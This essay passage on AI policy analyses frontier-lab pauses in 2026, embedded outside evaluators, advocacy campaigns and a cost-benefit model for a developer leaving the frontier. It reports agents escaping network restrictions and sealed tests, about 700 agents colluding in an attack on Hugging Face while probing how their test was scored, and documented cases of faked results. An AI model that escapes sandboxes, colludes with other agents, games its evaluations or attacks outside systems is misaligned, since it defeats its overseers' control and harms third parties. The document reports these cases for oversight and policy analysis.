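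The next pause followed a training exercise on 20 September in which an agent had to identify someone from clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI permanently ended that training run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

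OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems and found several ways to do it, which the company then closed. Even a short pause can evidently produce useful security work. But METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, which had found further weaknesses in a pilot review, said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

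In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground by withholding one version, since its GPT-6.2 Astra had almost caught up with Anthropic's best public model by late November.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had also escaped supposedly sealed tests and got into other organisations' systems. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that the company had delayed full internal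 use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

The table lists these steps by the date they became public. The last column gives what happened next, which may be unrelated to the pause.

| Made public | What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason | Stated cost | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models; parts of Astra's development and release | Two weeks for training, longer for the largest run; several weeks for Astra | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays" to research | Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own |
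| 31 August | Anthropic: riskier training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Better alignment and security | Not reported | OpenAI said Astra was safe enough to release |
| Late September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent reached the internet | No figure | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Late September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Internal safety tests | Not reported | Anthropic kept updating Mythos and Fable |
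| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Time to strengthen safeguards | No figure | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence; Google released more Gemini 4 models |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models; full internal use of one | No end date reported | Letting safeguards keep up | "Costly delays" | As above |
| 30 November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in research on making later ones more capable | 14 days after training | Slowing AI that improves itself | Not reported | As above |

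Outsiders can't tell how much a pause costs from phrases like "great cost" or "costly delays". OpenAI gave one number, an estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, but that covers the ongoing use of computing power rather than the cost of a pause. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do.

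Anthropic's delay did not visibly hurt its shareholders. Its shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but they were up about 10%, at $101.10, on the day Amodei announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and these had been volatile since the company listed on 19 November. Still, investors plainly didn't panic, which should reassure a board considering a pause. Their reaction also makes the delay less impressive as a costly signal, and it is weak evidence about the effects of a closure, which would leave shareholders owning far less.

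### The promise of embedded evaluators

One step did spread quickly. At 10 a.m. on 12 September, Amodei published his call for slower development and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

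The companies' agreement could have been a common reaction to the Hugging Face attack rather than a result of Anthropic's example. The attack had alarmed the whole industry that summer, and Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. The companies were also under political pressure, with congressional elections 51 days away and legislators demanding action. Sacks, who had by then left the government, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that otherwise he would regard the whole thing as another attempt at regulatory capture.

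The two companies' later actions are better evidence than their statements that day. Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. The choice was awkward because Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and several evaluators had signed an open letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Only METR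 has this level of access so far. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's permission to publish.

In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, a finding directly relevant to how urgent a slowdown is.

OpenAI took about a month longer and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

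- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI conceded that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
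- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) makes similar complaints, though the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.

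Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access, asking colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and getting no good answer. The three may hold a grudge, but the published terms support their view.

### What the White House Accord added

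At the end of September, between Altman's pledge and these agreements, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. All six agreed to independent assessments, and only two of them had already promised outside checks. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies still have a large say in what outsiders may see.

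The accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to do less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its four agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. A common standard can raise the commitments of companies that had promised nothing, but it can also give a company that had promised more an easier target.

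Safety frameworks spread in a similar way, with rivals copying the idea more readily than its demanding parts. Access for evaluators is also among the easier things for a developer to offer, since they can work while training continues. The spread of evaluators gives little support to the case for abstention, because a company that had closed would have no training runs to inspect.

### Whether rivals slowed down

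Nobody has clearly matched Anthropic's November delay. Later the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay that, according to Lotz, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI should become. She reports no new delay at OpenAI. The company may have felt it had done its share, since it had already paused twice that year.

Google released further Gemini 4 models during Anthropic's delay, but it must have begun work on them before it could have known about the delay, because developers need months to train and test a large model. 9to5Google had reported the announcement of the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, two months before Amodei's essay. Google might have brought a later release forward by a few days to take advantage of the delay, but nothing public suggests that it did. The releases show only that Google did not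 hold back models it was already developing.

If Google wanted to exploit the delay, the first signs would be larger chip orders or an earlier start to its next training run. The delay is only weeks old, and outsiders might not notice either sign for months. They might also not notice for months if Google had quietly decided to be more careful.

OpenAI's pauses are older but no easier to interpret. Anthropic disclosed a pause less than two weeks after OpenAI announced one in August, but Anthropic was also dealing with its own security incidents. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, hardly long enough for a rival to change its plans. China is a slightly better comparison, because its developers had not joined the American companies in their promises. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone there was having similar second thoughts, but that was one journalist's impression the day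 after Amodei's essay, and it isn't evidence of what Chinese companies did later.

### Whether six weeks is a lot

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei defends the six-week delay as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He has a point about the commercial risk, because leads on Epoch AI's index typically last only about seven weeks, and the delay could use up most of one. Anthropic may lose less than that, since its researchers can keep improving their methods before the run begins.

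Six weeks looks much smaller as time for safety research. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is about 12% of one year or 6% of two. Anthropic has used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues. Such issues can be fixed quickly, but nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to align much more capable models. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so he has little reason to expect much from a few more weeks of them.

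The 14-day wait has attracted harsher criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from AI that nobody can stop. The wait would then buy

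6 × 14 = 84 days.

He calls this optimistic, and it is, because it assumes that research stops during each wait, when Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model lets them work 20% faster than the last. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would take 14/1.2 days, or about 11.7, with the new one. They lose about 2.3 days each time, or 14 days over six generations. If each model doubles their speed, they lose seven days each time, or 42 in all. The wait does at least delay research more when AI is speeding it up the most, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown.

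Amodei calls the wait a first small step and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency increase this. On Häggström's generous assumptions, that would gain 360 to 540 days, which is in the range of the year or two that Amodei said would help so much. The difference between 14 and 60 days roughly measures how much longer Anthropic would accept waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

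Häggström thinks this reluctance is indefensible. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. He would prefer that the company stop altogether, and supports a proposal called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Amodei would reply that he does not think Anthropic is on that course, and that slowing down by more than America's lead over China would put less careful developers in front. But six weeks is much shorter than his own estimate of that lead, so Anthropic could wait longer without contradicting his argument.

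Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. That would be a harder decision than the first, because by then its rivals will have had six weeks to catch up and its new shareholders will have seen their progress.

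## Policy influence without building frontier models

A developer that left the frontier would have no more frontier models to delay, so to influence policy it would have to do what non-profits already do, such as investigating other companies, publishing warnings, lobbying legislators or organising protests. Some of these groups have attracted a lot of attention with few staff and no models of their own, but it is harder to show that they changed a law, a vote or a company's conduct.

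### An outside inquiry at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, many so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI systems with worse judgement than their own. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored.

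People had previously believed that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The inquiry therefore changed what the public knew, but it is hard to find anything OpenAI did differently because of it. The company had already paused training when the findings came out on 26 August, and the inquiry did not cover whether the company's repairs would work.

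The researchers gained better access over time. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 records it had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR also wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of all the worst incidents. It had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Developers can refuse such investigations unless a government requires them.

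METR has had more effect on company practice through the safety frameworks it helped invent, which California later made compulsory in SB 53. Encode AI, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law, said it codified commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. If the most careful developers left the frontier, there might be nobody to try the next idea from outside the industry before legislators considered it.

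### From a statement to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its open letter collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no leading developer paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who could sign without changing anything they did.

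Their signatures were still useful to ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies British parliamentarians. ControlAI begins its statement by noting that the heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and ends it by asking for binding regulation. The group began in December 2024 with about three people and no contacts in Parliament. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that by May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting the campaign went on to support it. This favourable assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, though they disclose this, and anyone can check the published names.

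The signatures led to activity in Parliament. In January 2026 Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in September. The government rejected the idea. It said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop anyone developing or misusing them abroad (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue*, 2026).

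Sobel also introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI wrote it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage the country's security because it can overpower or get round the authorities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government declined. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further without the government's backing.

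ControlAI has therefore got its own wording into a bill and an amendment, but neither has become law. Getting a law passed can take much more, as a successful British campaign shows. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began asking for a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

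The British government has since moved closer to what ControlAI wants. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards. The MPs on the committee called for an AI safety bill and a regulator with the power to pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Twelve days later Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, aiming for an international agreement.

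The parliamentarians' September letter, which ControlAI published, had asked Burnham to use the G20 in this way, but there are other explanations for his decision. The AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks, and a government department had just suffered a cyberattack that he believed involved AI. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The agreement he proposed would keep AI under human control and open developers to independent checks, but he did not call for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI probably helped make the subject respectable in Parliament, but we can't tell whether it changed Burnham's mind.

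### Two state laws

What outsiders won and lost is easier to see in American states, because they have passed laws. Encode, where Anthropic's critic Nathan Calvin works, was one of three groups that sponsored California's SB 53, meaning they promoted the bill alongside the senator who introduced it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the stronger SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed their recommendations, but legislators still weakened it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists more than a dozen changes they made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits, for example, and let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally instead of publishing their assessments.

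New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Industry groups had failed to stop it there, so they lobbied the governor, Kathy Hochul, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported. New York's governor can demand changes to a bill before signing it, and Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with something close to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators restored parts of their version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares the drafts with the final law.

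| Provision | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Kept | Kept |
| Independent audits | Removed | Removed |
| No release of models that the developer itself finds unreasonably dangerous | Never included | Removed |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Kept for some employees, removed for contractors | Removed; the sponsor thought labour law already covered most cases |
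| Largest fine | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | Cut from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for later violations |
| An office that can write further rules | Not included | Added |

The 72-hour deadline and the new office are probably the best examples of outsiders winning something against the industry's wishes. The office, which large developers have to fund, can ask developers for more information as the technology changes. But the industry opposed the bill as a whole, so its opposition doesn't show that any particular developer fought these two provisions. California's whistleblower protections also survived opposition from trade associations, though in a narrower form.

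Provisions that passed only because a developer supported them are harder to identify. The obvious candidate is SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. But an Assembly committee had already approved an earlier version by 10 votes to none. Anthropic's support might have mattered more to Governor Newsom, who could now sign a safety law without seeming to oppose the industry. However, he had asked for the advice the bill was based on, so he might have signed it anyway.

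Anthropic said it preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. A developer will usually support the kind of law it finds easiest to comply with. Neither California nor New York ended up requiring audits or banning the release of dangerous models, which would have constrained developers much more than publishing their plans.

### How developers use their access

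Non-builders have had the most success with legislators, while the industry has had the most success with the people who run governments. Hochul's rewrite is one example of the industry's success, and its access to British ministers may be another. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department responsible for AI, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total. The comparison with ControlAI is imperfect because it had concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers, and meetings are part of a minister's job. But the difference is large, and the count leaves out informal contacts. A developer that closed would gradually lose this access because it could no longer brief officials on the newest models,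 although its directors might keep their contacts for longer.

Companies and their owners can also spend far more. Leading the Future, a political fund, had more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. It spent three months campaigning to change the RAISE Act, according to the San Francisco Public Press. But the money may not have bought Governor Hochul's rewrite of the act. Transformer's sources said her changes went further than the state's technology lobby had wanted, so she may have had her own reasons.

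Research on how AI companies influence regulation mostly relies on people's impressions. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. If the experts are right, a company's greatest influence may come before anyone drafts a bill, when officials are still deciding what the problem is. Comparing drafts of bills, as in California and New York, would not reveal this earlier influence.

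A company with access to policymakers may still choose its words carefully to protect its business. In May 2023 a US senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then asked about jobs. After Altman answered about jobs, another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not mentioned his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". He had passed up an opportunity to tell the Senate about the risk of extinction, though he was willing to acknowledge it publicly two weeks later by signing the Center for AI Safety's statement.

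### People who resigned to speak

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected Google. Journalists and politicians around the world wanted to hear from him, and he won a Nobel Prize in physics the following year. But he was already one of the most respected people in the field before he left. Like Rotblat, he owed most of his authority to what he knew, and leaving made that authority easier to use. He supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it.

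Daniel Kokotajlo was much less famous when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a journalist revealed the terms, OpenAI released most former employees from such agreements and said it would not take back their shares. This is one of the clearest changes in company practice that anyone outside the frontier developers has helped bring about. Kokotajlo's refusal mattered partly because it showed the public how much employees could lose by not signing, but the journalist and the staff angered by her article also deserve credit.

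Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI systems taking over AI research, with one ending in which they kill everyone. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said the next month that he had read it. According to Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Vance was telling developers by September 2026, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But the administration has relied on a voluntary accord, and no public evidence connects the forecast to any of its decisions.

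Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that he too believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Burnham acknowledged the risks to national security the same week, and LBC connected his remarks with Hubinger's post. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, which suggests that governments may listen to people who haven't left a company, though he might not have written the post if Coxon hadn't resigned.

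*Guardrails for growth*, a report by a committee of MPs, also drew on evidence from former employees. They described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns, and the committee then recommended better protection for whistleblowers. The link to the evidence is unusually direct, though this is still only a recommendation. Such evidence comes from people who have worked at a frontier developer. If a company closed, hundreds of them would be free to give it, provided that the company also released them from their confidentiality agreements.

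### Books and protests

Yudkowsky and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. Their book reached far more people than their earlier papers, and MIRI researchers drafted the agreement for a worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues published. Lawmakers are now proposing similar measures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on Sobel's bill and on American legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Both measures would require the sponsors' governments to seek a worldwide ban.

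The similarity doesn't show that the book caused the bills. ControlAI drafted the British bill and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, which describes both as unlikely to pass. MIRI may still have had influence, because a book can make people more receptive to a lobbyist without leaving any trace in the text of a law.

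PauseAI organises protests, and its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) calls for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 until someone can guarantee their safety, and for an international agency to approve large training runs. Every leading developer has trained models well above that limit. PauseAI thinks individual countries should act now, but it doesn't expect countries or companies to give up their competitive advantage for long unless others do the same. Its position is therefore closer to conditional restraint than its name suggests.

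One of PauseAI's campaigns persuaded British legislators to take up its complaint against Google, but PauseAI had no way to make the company agree with it. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it, although the company had promised in Seoul to be open about its testing. PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office that June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter that PauseAI had organised, accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

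Protesters might also make more moderate campaigners' demands look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Leahy and Gabe, who want all progress towards human-level AI to stop, say that moderates undermine them, because politicians hear respected safety researchers endorse policies that let companies continue and conclude that hardly anyone wants to stop. Both effects could occur at once. A company that closed would be hard to dismiss as a fringe group, so it might do more than another protest to make a halt seem like a serious option.

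### Dependence on the companies

Outsiders who study frontier models need permission from the companies they are studying. OpenAI set the dates that METR's inquiry could cover and could remove almost any information that wasn't already public. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for its analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might have discouraged companies from inviting investigators again, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell how a less diplomatic version would have read.

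The pressure would be much weaker if companies had no choice about granting access. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that American air crash investigators get, and thought the law should compel it after serious incidents if OpenAI didn't. The British committee also wants evaluators to have a legal right of access. Groups like ControlAI and Encode don't need access to models to lobby for such a right, so they can do it without fear of losing anything. A former developer could help them by explaining which records investigators should demand and where a company might hide things.

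The other worry is that a sceptical official could reasonably question these groups' independence because of their funding and personal ties. ControlAI's backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Karnofsky is now at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

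These connections don't all create the same incentives. Someone who only wanted to protect an investment in Anthropic would be foolish to fund a campaign to ban what it is trying to build. Leahy and Gabe describe a subtler problem, which they call lying: people who want to keep their influence with the companies may say less than they believe. Several readers objected that it isn't dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy, such as a $15 minimum wage when you want $20. That is a fair defence as long as the campaigner also admits to wanting $20.

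If a developer shut down, its former staff would have less reason to hold back for its sake. But they would be highly employable, most obviously at the remaining developers. An official who heard them criticise those companies would want to know whether they owned shares in any of them or hoped to work for one.

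## Weighing the effects of abstaining against the influence given up

A developer that closed would lose much of its influence, though its former staff could go on campaigning, and the closure itself might change what governments do. Someone who cares only about lowering the risk of catastrophe can put these effects into one inequality. Abstaining is better than carrying on if

*D* + *pR* > *L*.

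*D* is the direct reduction in risk from the exit, after rivals have filled part of the gap. *p* is the probability that the exit triggers wider restraint that would not have happened otherwise, and *R* is how much that restraint would reduce the risk. *L* is the reduction in risk that the developer would have achieved through the influence it gives up by leaving. *D*, *R* and *L* are all measured in percentage points of the chance of catastrophe.

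### An invented example

Suppose that closing would cut the risk by 0.2 points directly and give up influence worth 1 point, and that wider restraint would be worth 10 points. These numbers are invented, as are the others below unless they come from a named source. The two sides balance when

*p* = (*L* − *D*) / *R* = (1 − 0.2) / 10 = 8%.

If wider restraint were worth only 2 points, the break-even probability would be 0.8/2, or 40%. So two directors could agree that a closure had a 15% chance of producing a new law and still disagree about closing, because one expects the law to impose a worldwide halt and the other expects it to add paperwork for companies.

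The direct effect could also be harmful, if less careful rivals did nearly all the work the developer gave up. With *D* at −0.2, the break-even probability rises from 8% to 12%. The closure might also cause a backlash. A 10% chance of a backlash that added 3 points of risk would add 0.3 points on average, raising the break-even probability from the original 8% to 11%.

The value of restraint depends heavily on how researchers use the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making its models more capable. In this scenario, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if the developer goes at full speed. It falls to 8% if the developer delays by up to a year to work on safety, then keeps putting its spare computing power into safety once development resumes. If wider restraint reduced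 the risk by a similar amount, a closure would be worthwhile even with little more than a 1% chance of triggering that restraint. But Gan took his numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If it hardly does, a year's delay mostly postpones the danger.

### What changes the terms

A bigger company with a longer lead has a larger direct effect when it stops building frontier AI, and more people notice. It also has more influence to lose, so we can't judge from its size alone whether it should stop.

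A reputation for caution usually counts in favour of staying, because a careful company does more good at the frontier and its replacements are more likely to be worse. The effect on *p* is harder to predict, because people may find a cautious company's warning sincere but unsurprising. They would be much more surprised if a company known for recklessness closed and said its product was too dangerous.

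Suppose a careless company is in third place. Leaving might cut the risk by 0.3 points directly, because its rivals would do the same work more safily, while staying might cut it by only 0.1 points through the company's influence on safety. The company should then leave even if nobody pays attention to its exit. Influence is therefore a reason to stay only for developers whose influence is good, though presumably every developer thinks its own influence is good.

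Publicity mainly affects *p*, since officials can't respond to an exit they haven't noticed. Stating clear reasons for leaving can also affect *R*. A company that asks for a specific law, such as a ban on training above a stated size, makes it harder for a government to respond with something much weaker.

Officials are more likely to listen soon after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason to wait for one, but restraint that comes late prevents less. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating an existing model from the danger of training a stronger one. Halting training removes only the second danger, so if governments act late, any dangerous models that companies have already built will remain.

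The direct effect of an exit could disappear if the staff join rivals and the company sells its models to the highest bidder. More of the staff's influence survives if they join government institutes or non-profits. Money would also help preserve influence. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That would pay for about sixteen years of safety research at $5 billion a year. In practice much less would be available, because Anthropic has enormous contracts for computing power and its new shareholders thought they were buying part of a growing business.

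### Two common errors

A developer that leaves would keep some of its influence, though people who defend staying sometimes treat all of it as lost. Its published methods would still be available, SB 53 would still be law in California, and its former directors could still testify, at least while their knowledge was fresh. If 40% of the influence in the first example survived, *L* would fall from 1 to 0.6 and the break-even probability from 8% to 4%.

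A developer that stays may also lose the influence it has today, since companies rarely keep the lead for long. *L* should be the influence the company would have over the coming years if it stayed, including years when it was behind, minus the influence it would keep after leaving.

In the 2025 argument over Anthropic, someone imagined a person who put the risk of doom at 15% if Anthropic built AGI and 30% if another company did. Anthropic's presence would be worth less than the 15-point difference, because it might not get there first, and a rival could build a dangerous model afterwards even if it did. If Anthropic had a 30% chance of being first, and the first AGI determined the outcome, its presence would reduce the risk by 4.5 points, minus whatever it added by speeding up the race.

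Supporters of closing can make the opposite error of crediting the exit with every law that follows it. Suppose governments have a 30% chance of imposing serious restraint anyway, and a closure would raise this to 35%. Then *p* is the difference, 5%, which is below the 8% needed in the first example, even though 35% is well above it. The mistake would be easy to make now, because Burnham already plans to seek an international agreement in 2027. If a developer closed in January and governments reached an agreement that autumn, many people would say the closure had caused it.

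The closure might still have helped make the agreement stronger or bring it forward. But if governments would have acted two years later anyway, *R* should include only the risk avoided by acting two years sooner. If a developer's lobbying makes a law more likely, the loss of that lobbying can reduce *p* or add to *L*, but doing both would count it twice.

### Cheaper ways to send the signal

Even if closing is better than carrying on, a less drastic option may be better than both. This table compares four options, assuming that wider restraint is worth 10 points.

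| Option | Direct reduction in risk | Influence lost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Leave the frontier for safety research | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Delay for a year without waiting for rivals | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Promise to stop on a set date unless a stated condition is met | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Suppose closing had a 15% chance of triggering restraint and leaving for safety research had a 12% chance. Closing would reduce the risk by 0.2 + 1.5 − 1, or 0.7 points. Leaving for safety research would reduce it by 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.6, or 0.8 points. Closing is well above its break-even probability but is still the worse choice. On these numbers, its chance of triggering restraint would have to be at least 4 points higher than that of leaving for safety research to reduce the risk as much.

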